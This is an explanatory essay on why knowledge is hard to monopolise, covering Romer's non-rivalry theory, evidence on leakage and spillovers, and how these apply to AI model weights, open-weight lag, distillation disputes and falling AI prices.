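# Why knowledge is hard to monopolise, and how AI could change credit, status and the value of expertise

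## What does it mean to say that knowledge cannot be used up?

Economists treat knowledge as an unusual good because it is *non-rival*, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. A loaf of bread is gone once someone eats it, but the recipe works just as well after a million people have baked from it. Non-rivalry helps explain why living standards have kept rising, and it also makes knowledge awkward to sell and hard to keep to oneself. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies face this difficulty because they sell the use of knowledge that they would like to keep from competitors. Their systems also offer anyone the kind of knowledge that lawyers, programmers and scientists have long sold at a high price.

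In an August 1813 letter to Isaac McPherson, Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another. Someone who "lights his taper at mine" (a taper is a thin candle) gets light "without darkening me", an image that writers on the subject still quote. Jefferson also claims in the same passage that a person can possess an idea exclusively only while keeping it private, because once it is out everyone has it and nobody can give it back. The candle image describes what happens when several people use an idea. Whether anyone can stop them is a separate question, so Jefferson could be wrong about that even if the image is exactly right.

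### Rivalry and excludability

The economist Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, kept these matters apart with two terms from the study of public finance. A good is *rival* if one person's use of it prevents another's, and non-rival if it does not. A good is *excludable* if its owner can stop others from using it, whether by law, secrecy or technical means. The two properties can combine in four ways, and Romer's own examples cover them all:

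| | Excludable | Not excludable in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A car | A space in a shopping-centre car park |
| **Non-rival** | Software with copy protection | The findings of basic physics |

The parking space is rival because only one car fits in it, but guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

Most commercial knowledge sits between the two columns. It is *partially excludable*, meaning that its owner has partial or temporary protection. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, described a case from the newspaper in which two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont demanded $10 million not to reveal how it made Lycra. (A nonconvexity, roughly, is a fixed cost or increasing return that upsets the standard theory of competition.) Romer pointed out that this is an odd sort of theft, since Du Pont could have gone on using its process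 whatever they did. The company stood to lose its ability to keep others from using it. If rivals had learned the process for free, economists would call their gain a *spillover*, a benefit from new knowledge that goes to people who did not pay for it.

Romer's later essay *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years* draws the distinction more sharply, treating rivalry as a fact about what it is possible to produce and excludability as a result of the rules a society chooses. This is a little too simple, because encryption and secrecy can exclude people without any special rule, and his 1990 definition allowed for technology as well as law. Still, it shows that a statute can easily change who may use a piece of software but could not make a proof rival.

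Knowledge can be lost through neglect, even though it cannot be used up. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of Romer's work by the growth economist Charles Jones, mentions Roman concrete as an idea that people forgot and may have had to reinvent.

### The idea, the copy and the person who knows it

Non-rivalry is an idealisation, as Romer accepted, because every idea needs a carrier, such as paper, a disk or a brain, and all carriers are rival. The important point is that a design costs far more to create than to copy. General Electric put its investment in the design of its turbine blades at more than $200 million, while another copy of the drawings costs about as much as a photocopy.

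Unlike a theorem or a blueprint, a skill such as the ability to add is rival, because the person who has it cannot be in two places at once or work on many problems at the same time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. The skill is also lost when the person dies, while any theorem or blueprint they left behind remains.

In *Human Capital and Knowledge*, Romer traced how knowledge moves between these forms, using the example of a carpenter who knows that a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 units contains a right angle. While the fact is only in the carpenter's head, it is part of a rival skill. Once the carpenter writes it in a book, it becomes *codified knowledge*, meaning knowledge recorded so that others can use it without its author, and any number of people can read copies of the book at once. To use it, though, each reader has to turn the text back into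 skill, which is what education is for. Writing knowledge down and learning it from a text both take effort and resources. Early AI researchers tried to write down everything an expert knew in so-called expert systems, and found this much harder than they had imagined.

Part of the difficulty is *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but cannot fully write down. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark, "We can know more than we can tell", and gives the examples of riding a bicycle and recognising an adult's face in a baby photograph. Traditional computer programs needed explicit rules, so they could not perform tacit skills. AI systems that learn from examples can acquire such skills. This changes the economics of a skill, because whoever holds the trained system can copy it like any other file, even if nobody has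 managed to state the rules. The computers that run the copies are still rival goods.

Romer concluded from this that what is in someone's head is almost perfectly excludable, and that people do not absorb one another's knowledge merely by being close together. The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier noted, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), that employees who change firms spread information. Both can be true because they concern exclusion by different people. An engineer can decline to explain a process to a new employer, but the old employer, who paid for the process, has much less power to stop the engineer from explaining it.

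### Why price-taking competition cannot pay for ideas

In his best-known argument, Romer derives a problem about money from non-rivalry. He writes output as F(A, X), where A is ideas and X is all the rival inputs, such as workers, buildings and materials.

Suppose a firm doubles its rival inputs, X, and leaves its ideas, A, unchanged. It can build an identical factory across the road, hire identical workers and use the same design in both places. Output doubles, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Economists call this constant returns to scale. Now suppose the firm also doubles A by improving the design. If better ideas raise output at all, output must more than double: F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Production therefore has increasing returns to ideas and rival inputs taken together.

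Romer illustrated this with a disk drive of the period. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage ("trillion" in the paper is an error). With two factories and 200 workers, it makes 4 million. If the firm had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive. The two factories would then have made 6 million megabytes a year, three times the original output from twice as much of every input.

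In the textbook model of competition, firms are *price-takers*: each is too small to influence the market price, and each pays every input its *marginal product*, the value of what one more unit of that input adds. In the example of the firm with two factories and the original design, each factory with its workers adds 2 million megabytes. If the firm pays the owners and workers of each factory the value of those 2 million, it pays out the value of all 4 million and has nothing left for the engineers who designed the drive. More generally, a theorem of Euler's implies that under constant returns in X, paying each rival input its marginal product uses up all the output, so any additional payment for A means a loss.

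The same thing shows up in a firm's costs. Suppose a design costs 1 million to make and each copy costs 1. The average cost is 11 at 100,000 copies, 2 at a million and 1.10 at ten million, but it never falls to 1. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of a copy, revenue covers only the copies, and the firm loses the whole million however many it sells.

Some defenders of price-taking replied that land or managerial talent is in fixed supply, so nobody can double every input, and that the earnings of these scarce factors might pay for research. Romer called the first point a red herring, because the argument requires only that one activity could double its inputs by drawing them from other activities. The firm also cannot spend the scarce factors' earnings on engineers, because it needs that money to keep the land or the manager from going elsewhere. Patents do not support price-taking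 either, since a patent lets a chip maker such as Intel charge more than the cost of a copy and so gives it some monopoly power.

Much of this was in print before 1990. Arrow, William Nordhaus and Karl Shell wrote about the peculiar economics of knowledge in the 1960s, and by 1973 Shell had used the factory-doubling argument and seen that payments to ordinary inputs would exhaust output. Jones credits Romer with putting non-rivalry at the centre, and with a complete model in which firms search for ideas because they expect temporary profits from them. Non-rivalry matters so much for growth because one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the first spreadsheet program could make any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person.

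Romer's model assumed that a constant research effort yields constant percentage growth in knowledge, and this assumption has held up badly. Research effort has risen steeply while growth has not, and Jones cites estimates that the productivity of research is falling by about 5% a year. The factory-doubling argument does not rely on this assumption. If anything, dropping the assumption strengthens the argument, because Jones shows that under it growth could continue for ever even if knowledge were rival. Without it, non-rivalry becomes important to explaining how growth can last.

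### Free use against the incentive to invent

So once a design exists, everyone who values it at more than the cost of a copy should have it. But if everyone can get it at that cost, it may never get made. Arrow stated this dilemma in 1962, adding that inventors who live off property rights succeed exactly to the extent that people underuse their inventions. In the example above, a price of 2 lets the firm break even at a million copies. Someone willing to pay 1.50 then goes without, although a copy costs only 1 to make.

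The harm from exclusion depends on demand. In one example in Romer's *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, doubling the price above marginal cost destroys a quarter of the benefit from a new product like the mobile phone. Spreading the product from a village of a hundred people to a connected world of ten billion multiplies the benefit by a hundred million. On those numbers, a society can tolerate a good deal of exclusion, provided that it leads people to produce the idea and does not stop it from spreading.

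Excluding people who don't pay is also only one way to fund new knowledge. Taxes fund much basic research, and a state could in principle reward inventors and let everyone use the results for free. *The Economics of Knowledge* (Pollock, 2008), a review of the theory, explains that governments don't fund all knowledge this way because pieces of knowledge differ so much, and their value is so uncertain beforehand, that a central planner would struggle to choose what to fund.

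Boldrin and Levine (2002) make the main challenge to this whole line of reasoning in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*. They argue that an idea has no economic value apart from the copies of it and the people who have learned it. People pay for these, and both are rival. Copying also takes time. In their model, the inventor owns the first copy and sells it in a competitive market without a patent, at a price that reflects all the later copies buyers can make from it. The invention happens if that first sale covers the cost of inventing. They point to films, which can recover their costs during their first run in cinemas.

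Romer objected that the inventor in this model is the only seller of a new good, and so a monopolist, yet the model assumes that the inventor takes the price as given. In Equitable Growth's *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?*, the economist Dietrich Vollrath showed that three claims cannot all be true together: that doubling the rival inputs doubles output, that non-rival ideas earn something, and that every rival input earns its full marginal product. Boldrin and Levine give up the non-rival ideas, while Romer gives up the full marginal product. Romer has the stronger case, because firms do earn money from designs that they can reuse at no cost. Still, Boldrin and Levine are right that a head start can be worth a lot. The example with the million-unit design depends on whether the first sale could fetch a million, which it could for some inventions.

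Their case also shows why "knowledge cannot be monopolised" is a stronger claim than "knowledge is non-rival". A recipe survives being used almost by definition, but whether its owner can keep it from others is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a recipe, a turbine blade and an AI model. Arrow gave two reasons to expect leaks. Using information productively tends to reveal it, and it is hard to define in law where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. But Du Pont had a secret that someone thought worth $10 million. We need evidence to determine how fast ideas leak in practice.

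### What stays scarce

Knowledge can spread to everyone without loss, but several things that people get from having it depend on others not having it.

Expertise is knowledge or skill in a particular field that people will pay for because it is both useful and scarce. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, compare two jobs that both involve preventing collisions. In the United States, the median air traffic controller earns $137,380 a year and the median crossing guard earns $36,370. The controller's job takes years of training, while most adults could do the guard's. If everyone could direct aircraft, planes would land as safely as before, but controllers' pay would fall.

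*Credit* is public recognition that a particular person or group produced a piece of knowledge. Its most prized form is *priority*, recognition for establishing a result first. A million people can understand the same theorem, but only the first to prove it gets priority.

*Status* is a person's rank in the esteem of others. It is a *positional good*, meaning that its value comes from having more of it than other people, so progress cannot give everybody a high rank.

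A *signal* is something observable that shows hidden ability because able people can produce it more easily than others can. Readers can infer a writer's ability from a polished essay only as long as a weaker writer would have found it much harder to produce.

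## How quickly does knowledge spread, and who gains from it?

Owners of knowledge can have trouble selling it even before it leaks. As Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Economists call this the information paradox. Suppose a chemist offers a paint maker a way to halve drying times. The paint maker wants to know the method before agreeing a price, but once the chemist has explained it, the paint maker can use it without paying.

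A cautious buyer can base an offer on what similar information has been worth, but then someone with an unusually good idea gets the price of an ordinary one. Even a successful sale creates a competitor, because the first buyer can pass the information on at almost no cost. The owner could avoid both problems by keeping the idea for private use. Arrow thought this was wasteful and might not pay well either, since the person who discovers something may not be the one best able to use it.

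Arrow also saw that a seller with legal rights over the use of information, such as a patent holder, can reveal it and still charge for it. Sellers can sometimes show that a thing works without showing how, for instance by letting the paint dry in front of the buyer. The paradox makes knowledge harder to sell, but firms still trade technology on a large scale. Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) collected data on technology deals between publicly held US firms for *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, and a University of Groningen summary puts the gains from this trade at about 10% of the firms' total revenue.

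### How long rivals take to find out and to copy

The economist Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) was the first systematic attempt to measure how quickly firms' secrets reach their rivals, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail what the product or process was and how it worked within about a year of its development. These averages come from manufacturers in the early 1980s and rely on what firms believed their rivals knew, but they suggest that a typical industrial secret lasted about a year.

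Some firms share knowledge deliberately. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, small plants that mainly melt scrap. The four largest firms, including two that did major development work of their own, all traded know-how with other firms.

Finding out how a product works is only part of copying it. *Mansfield's Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. The study compared the cost of each original product with the cost of legally imitating it, from applied research through to building the plant and starting to sell. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. The cost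 ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 40% or above 90%.

Patents often did little to slow imitators. Rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of launch. Firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11% overall and about 30% for prescription drugs. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, but by four years or more for about 15%.

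Scientific knowledge spreads on a similar timescale. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, uses citations to track this spread through the US economy. The most common lag between one firm's scientific paper and another firm's citation of it averaged 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, presumably because a citation appears only after someone has learned of an idea and used it.

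### Who gets the benefit

If rivals copy a product within a few years, competition should push its price down and pass most of the benefit to customers. Nordhaus examined whether new technology in the United States had led mainly to lower prices or to higher profits. He estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in the postwar period, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

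This number is based on estimates that innovators captured about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and competitors caught up. If the yearly benefit to society stays the same, the innovator's share falls to about 2.3% after five years and below 1% after ten, while customers continue to benefit long after that.

Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profit above the normal return on investment and risk, so a firm could recover its research costs, earn an ordinary profit and still count as capturing none of the benefit. The share also varies by industry. Drug companies, with well-defined products and strong patents, may keep a lot of the benefit, while better weather forecasting is mostly public knowledge and earns nobody much extra profit. Investors can badly overestimate this share. Nordhaus calculated that the roughly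 $6 trillion rise in the value of computer and internet firms between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those firms could keep 90% of the benefit they created. His estimates for the whole economy would have justified a rise of about $400 billion.

A different approach compares the *private return* on research, which goes to the firm that pays for it, with the *social return*, which includes everyone else's gains and losses. The comparison is difficult partly because research affects other firms in opposite ways. Firms that use similar technology learn from it, while firms that sell similar products lose customers. If the second effect were larger, companies might be spending too much on research, as in an arms race.

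Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close firms were in technology and, separately, in their markets. For technology, they listed the share of each firm's patents in each of several hundred classes and calculated

closeness = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| |Tⱼ|)

where Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the two firms' lists of shares. The result is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if the firms have no class in common. A firm with half its patents in batteries and half in motors, for example, scores about 0.71 with a firm that patents only batteries. Each firm's exposure to outside knowledge is then the sum of all other firms' accumulated research, weighted by closeness. The researchers did the same for markets, with sales in place of patents. To check that research was causing the effects, they used changes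 in federal and state tax breaks, which altered what firms spent on it.

Across 705 firms, with data up to 2001, the gains from learning outweighed the lost sales, and the social return was at least twice the private return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data to 2015. They estimated that additional research returned 58% to society and 14% to the firm, a ratio of about four. They also tested whether firms had got better at keeping knowledge to themselves, as some economists feared, and found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise between 1995 and 2004.

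A ratio of four is probably too high. The method treats everything one firm learns from another as free, although some of it comes through licences and other deals. When Arqué-Castells and Spulber counted those deals, the private return rose and the gap between social and private returns narrowed. But researchers have found a gap in nearly every study. Mansfield's group had earlier studied 17 industrial innovations individually and found a median social return of 56%, compared with a private return of 25%. Two teams that the National Science Foundation hired to repeat the work found gaps at least as large. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, looked at the whole economy and concluded that the benefits of innovation are many times its cost, even on conservative assumptions.

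A private return of 14% out of 58% is a much larger share than Nordhaus's 2.2%, but the two figures measure different things. The 14% is the return on one more dollar of spending, and it includes the ordinary return that a firm needs to make research worthwhile. Nordhaus left out that ordinary return and looked at all innovation together.

### Celera's genes and Bell's patents

These estimates don't directly measure what happens when an owner of knowledge shuts others out. To study that, economists have looked for cases in which exclusion began or ended for reasons largely unrelated to how useful the knowledge was.

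During the race to sequence the human genome, the company Celera sequenced some genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Celera charged commercial users for access to its data on those genes and forbade anyone to redistribute it. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, which had happened for all of them by 2003. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with genes the public project had sequenced over the same period. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development, such as the creation of diagnostic tests, by around 20% to 30%. The difference was still visible in 2009, several years after the restrictions had ended.

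Williams found no sign, in what scientists knew about the genes beforehand, that Celera's were less interesting. She also found that work on a given gene increased once the restrictions ended. But the result doesn't extend to every kind of exclusion. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no important effect on later work, on average. One possible reason is that a patent makes public what it protects, while Celera's terms restricted access to the data.

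In 1956 the Bell System, which dominated the American telephone business, settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. More than half had nothing to do with telecommunications, because Bell's laboratories had done a lot of wartime and basic research. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's outside telecommunications, but had no effect within it. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, so an outsider who improved a switchboard had hardly anyone to sell it to.

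Together the two cases are good evidence that exclusion holds back people who would build on an idea, but weaker evidence about whether the idea would have existed without exclusion. Celera might not have sequenced anything if it had expected to give the data away. The Bell order covered only existing patents, so it could not have discouraged the research that had produced them.

### What slows copying down

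Knowledge can also fail to spread even when nobody is guarding it. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser from published designs. *The TEA Set* (1974) reported that none of them got one working from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who understood the laser but had never built it was not enough. Although researchers in the field published their results, some of the knowledge needed was tacit, and it spread only as fast as people could visit and talk to each other. This evidence covers only one type of laser, and builders did learn to make it with time.

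Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1998), in *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, studied where and when new biotechnology firms appeared between 1976 and 1989. The best predictor was how many "star" scientists, those who published the most discoveries of genetic sequences, worked nearby. Any library could get their papers, but few people had mastered the new techniques. A star could therefore earn money from published science for as long as other people found it hard to do. Some stars may have moved to places where the industry was about to grow anyway, so the study cannot show that a star was the reason each firm existed. It does suggest that some apparent knowledge spillovers are really scarce experts selling their skill.

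To benefit from leaked knowledge, a firm also has to understand it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that research gives a firm new findings and also makes it better at using other people's, an ability they called *absorptive capacity*. If a firm has to do research in order to use outside knowledge, more of that knowledge may be a reason to spend more on research. The usual argument, that the firm would spend less, assumes that firms can use outside knowledge without doing research themselves. Mansfield's evidence fits Cohen and Levinthal's view, since firms and countries that spent heavily on research were quicker to take up inventions from elsewhere. So the first people to benefit from a leak are often those who already know nearly as much as the inventor.

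Owners of knowledge can add their own barriers to its spread. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 industrial research laboratories in the United States, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh found that firms in most manufacturing industries relied more on secrecy and on being first to market than on patents. Chemical firms often used patents to stop rivals from developing substitutes. Makers of semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, whose products can involve a great many patents, more often used patents to force rivals to negotiate.

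Patenting can also help imitators, because a firm has to disclose information it could have kept secret. Two of the unpatented products in Mansfield's sample would have been cheaper and quicker to imitate if they had been patented. Drugs depend more on patents, because without one an imitator could often work out what was in a new drug and start making it fairly quickly and cheaply. Firms told Mansfield's group that they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection. Most of these were drugs, and when drugs were excluded the share fell below a quarter.

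### Can slow copying pay for inventions?

In Boldrin and Levine's argument, an inventor who sells the first copy without a patent depends on copying being slow. The argument also requires customers to be impatient, as Marchese and Privileggi (2019) explain in *A Competitive Idea-Based Growth Model*. Early buyers pay extra because they want the new product now and copies take time to make, which makes the first copy more valuable.

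Whether an inventor can recover the cost of an invention by selling the first copy depends on demand and on the speed of copying. Suppose a design costs 1 million to create and one copy can earn 300,000 in its first year. The number of copies then doubles every year, and each doubling cuts the yearly earnings of a single copy to a quarter. Total earnings therefore halve each year, from 300,000 to 150,000 to 75,000, and add up to 600,000 over time. Nobody would pay more than that for the first copy, so the inventor loses at least 400,000. If demand is the same but the number of copies grows tenfold each year, the total is only about 333,000. Faster copying makes the first copy worth more, however, if a lower price attracts enough new customers to raise total earnings. Boldrin and Levine's mechanism can therefore work for some inventions, though not all, even when copying is very fast.

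Romer objects that such an inventor is really a monopolist. Marchese and Privileggi add a practical objection, that Boldrin and Levine don't really explain how a seller finds out what each buyer would be willing to pay, and mostly give examples in which the income was large enough. Marchese and Privileggi's own model keeps Romer's view that ideas are non-rival, but price-taking firms still pay for research. This requires each firm to pay a price matched to what the knowledge is worth to it, known as a *Lindahl price*. Sellers must be able to observe each firm's size, no firm may share the knowledge it rents, and in the basic version patents last for ever and nobody infringes them. Competition can pay for non-rival ideas under these conditions, but they amount to perfect exclusion, and the evidence on leaks shows that real owners are far from having that.

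Firms in Mansfield's sample regularly launched products that others could copy for two-thirds of the original cost or less, mainly because they expected to make money before imitators arrived. Outside the drug industry, most said they would have gone ahead without a patent. This supports Boldrin and Levine's view that many inventions don't need patents. It doesn't support their claim that such markets are perfectly competitive, because a firm that profits from a head start is charging more than the cost of a copy while it lasts.

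### Where a monopoly lasts

Most monopolies of knowledge are partial and end within a few years. The exceptions tend to depend on something besides the idea itself. For about one in seven of Mansfield's 48 products, imitation cost at least as much as the original invention. This was often because the innovator had specialised know-how from years of making related products, which was not in any patent and was hard for rivals to acquire.

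Expensive equipment can also slow the spread of new techniques. In American coal mining, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years after the first commercial use of an important new technique for all the major firms to adopt it. These techniques included the continuous mining machine and, in steel, the continuous wide strip mill, neither of which was a secret. Techniques that required larger investments tended to spread more slowly, so a steel company could know all about a new kind of mill for years before it could run one.

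## Can the companies that run AI systems keep the knowledge in them to themselves?

An AI company can keep some parts of its system secret for years, but it reveals others whenever it makes a sale. Much of what the system has learned is stored in a file of *model weights*, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Weights are non-rival, like a recipe, because copying the file leaves the original intact. They are also fairly easy to keep secret, because customers don't need the file. They send questions to the company's servers and get back answers. If the company publishes the file, the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone may download and run it.

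| Part of the system | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Published training text | No | Only weakly, through copyright |
| Private data, such as customers' conversations | No | Yes, by secrecy |
| Training methods | No | Partially, until papers or staff reveal them |
| Model weights | No | Yes, unless the company publishes them or someone steals them |
| Chips that run the model | Yes | Yes, as ordinary property |
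| Answers | No | Only until a customer publishes them |

Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, is an example of the first row. Every laboratory started from it, according to the technology blog Interconnected, without reducing what was available to the others. Chips are different because while a chip is working on one customer's problem, nobody else can use that capacity.

People who worry that a few companies will monopolise knowledge may be thinking of the ideas behind AI, the trained models, or the computing power the models need. A company could control one of these without controlling the others. For example, a rival might know how to train a leading model but be unable to afford the chips.

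### Solving a problem once

Training an AI model is a one-off cost, but running it costs money every time. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, describes a hypothetical case in which the first AI able to build the web interface for a complex economic model charges $50,000 for the job. If a university pays that and puts the finished code online, the thousandth person to use the code pays almost nothing for a copy and uses none of the chips that produced it, though they may need time to learn how it works. Spread over a thousand users, the original cost is $50 each. If each of them had paid an AI to do the job from scratch, they would have spent $50 million in total.

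The job gets cheaper over time. If the price fell tenfold a year, which Epoch AI treats as the optimistic case, the same job would cost $500 after two years. A thousand separate runs would still cost $500,000, ten times as much as running it once at the original price and sharing the result.

Easy questions, by contrast, cost so little to answer with AI that there is little reason to search for a published answer, or to publish one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna can answer a multiple-choice question in PhD-level science for $0.0004, getting about 75% right. A thousand people asking the same question separately would spend a total of 40 cents. Someone who earns $30 an hour earns that much in 48 seconds, so a longer search for an existing answer would cost more in that one person's time.

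### How quickly methods leak

Training methods spread through papers, conversations between researchers and staff who change employers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model* (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power. Knowing that something is possible may itself encourage rivals to work on it. By comparison, Mansfield's manufacturers thought their rivals took about a year to learn how a new product worked.

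Imitators still have to pay for some research of their own. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on computing for experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they have to find out for themselves what works. Staff also move in both directions, and the leading companies can offer higher salaries. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The leaders can also read whatever their more open rivals publish. A monopoly on ideas therefore looks very hard to keep, but leaks don't necessarily let the followers catch up.

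### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the spread of AI models by how long ago a closed model could do what the best open-weight model does now, using a composite index of test scores. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows daily until a stronger open model appears. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

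Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if it was statistically level with an earlier closed one. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have not been closing the gap.

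The lag also depends on the test. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, but not easily on private ones, whose questions they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to the lag a user would notice. In cyber security, the lag is 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

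All of these figures understate the lead of any company that has a better model it hasn't released. They also measure something other than leakage, because the owner of every open-weight model chose to give it away. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next ones closed, at least at first. The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success with open weights. If a few companies stopped releasing open-weight models, the public could fall much further behind even if ideas still travelled between laboratories as fast as before.

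Published weights also don't reveal how to make the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Users can run and adapt these models, but can't rebuild them from what the companies have published.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Competitors can learn from the answers an AI company sells. In *distillation*, developers train one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil their models.

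In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a news report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Also in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and saved them a lot of time and money.

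The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* printed a reply, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In it, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime calls distillation common across the industry and compares the complaints to kicking away a ladder. Both sides have an obvious interest in the matter. Even if the companies have counted the exchanges correctly, the number doesn't show how much the rival models improved.

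DeepSeek used distillation to train smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. On a hard science test, R1 scored 72%, a version with 32 billion weights scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. On a mathematics test, the 1.5-billion-weight version scored 84%, compared with 97% for R1. Smaller models seem to keep narrow skills better than broad knowledge. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can let a follower get several times more from its computing power, but probably not ten times more.

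In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that even this role is shrinking. Borrowed answers are most useful as first examples when a model moves into a new field. After that, developers need a long period of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model improves through trial and error. Lambert also argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for its answers to have been used to train Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models of the summer. The best source of answers is often a smaller model rather than the most capable one, so an open-weight model might serve just as well. Lambert's account is more specific about the training process than the agencies' public summary, and it suggests that distillation does help followers but doesn't explain all of their performance.

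Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is also hard to stop. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market where resellers sell Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists access to American models, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers log the conversations and sell the logs to model makers. Uren expects government action to have little effect on this trade. American export controls on two of Anthropic's models probably would have prevented distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone from using the models. The controls were lifted at the end of June 2026. As Arrow pointed out, using information tends to reveal it. A company can reveal less by selling fewer answers, but then it earns less from the model.

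### What has happened to prices

By some measures, the price of a given AI ability has fallen very fast, whereas a company with a lasting monopoly on that ability could have kept its price high. Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests had dropped by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Answering the same kind of science question cost about 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

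The price falls fastest, by about 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score, and the decline slows to 32% after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge extra for a new ability until competitors arrive. Part of the fall comes from technical progress, though. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a smaller drop, by a factor of five to ten a year. They attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, with cheaper hardware and stronger competition also contributing to the drop.

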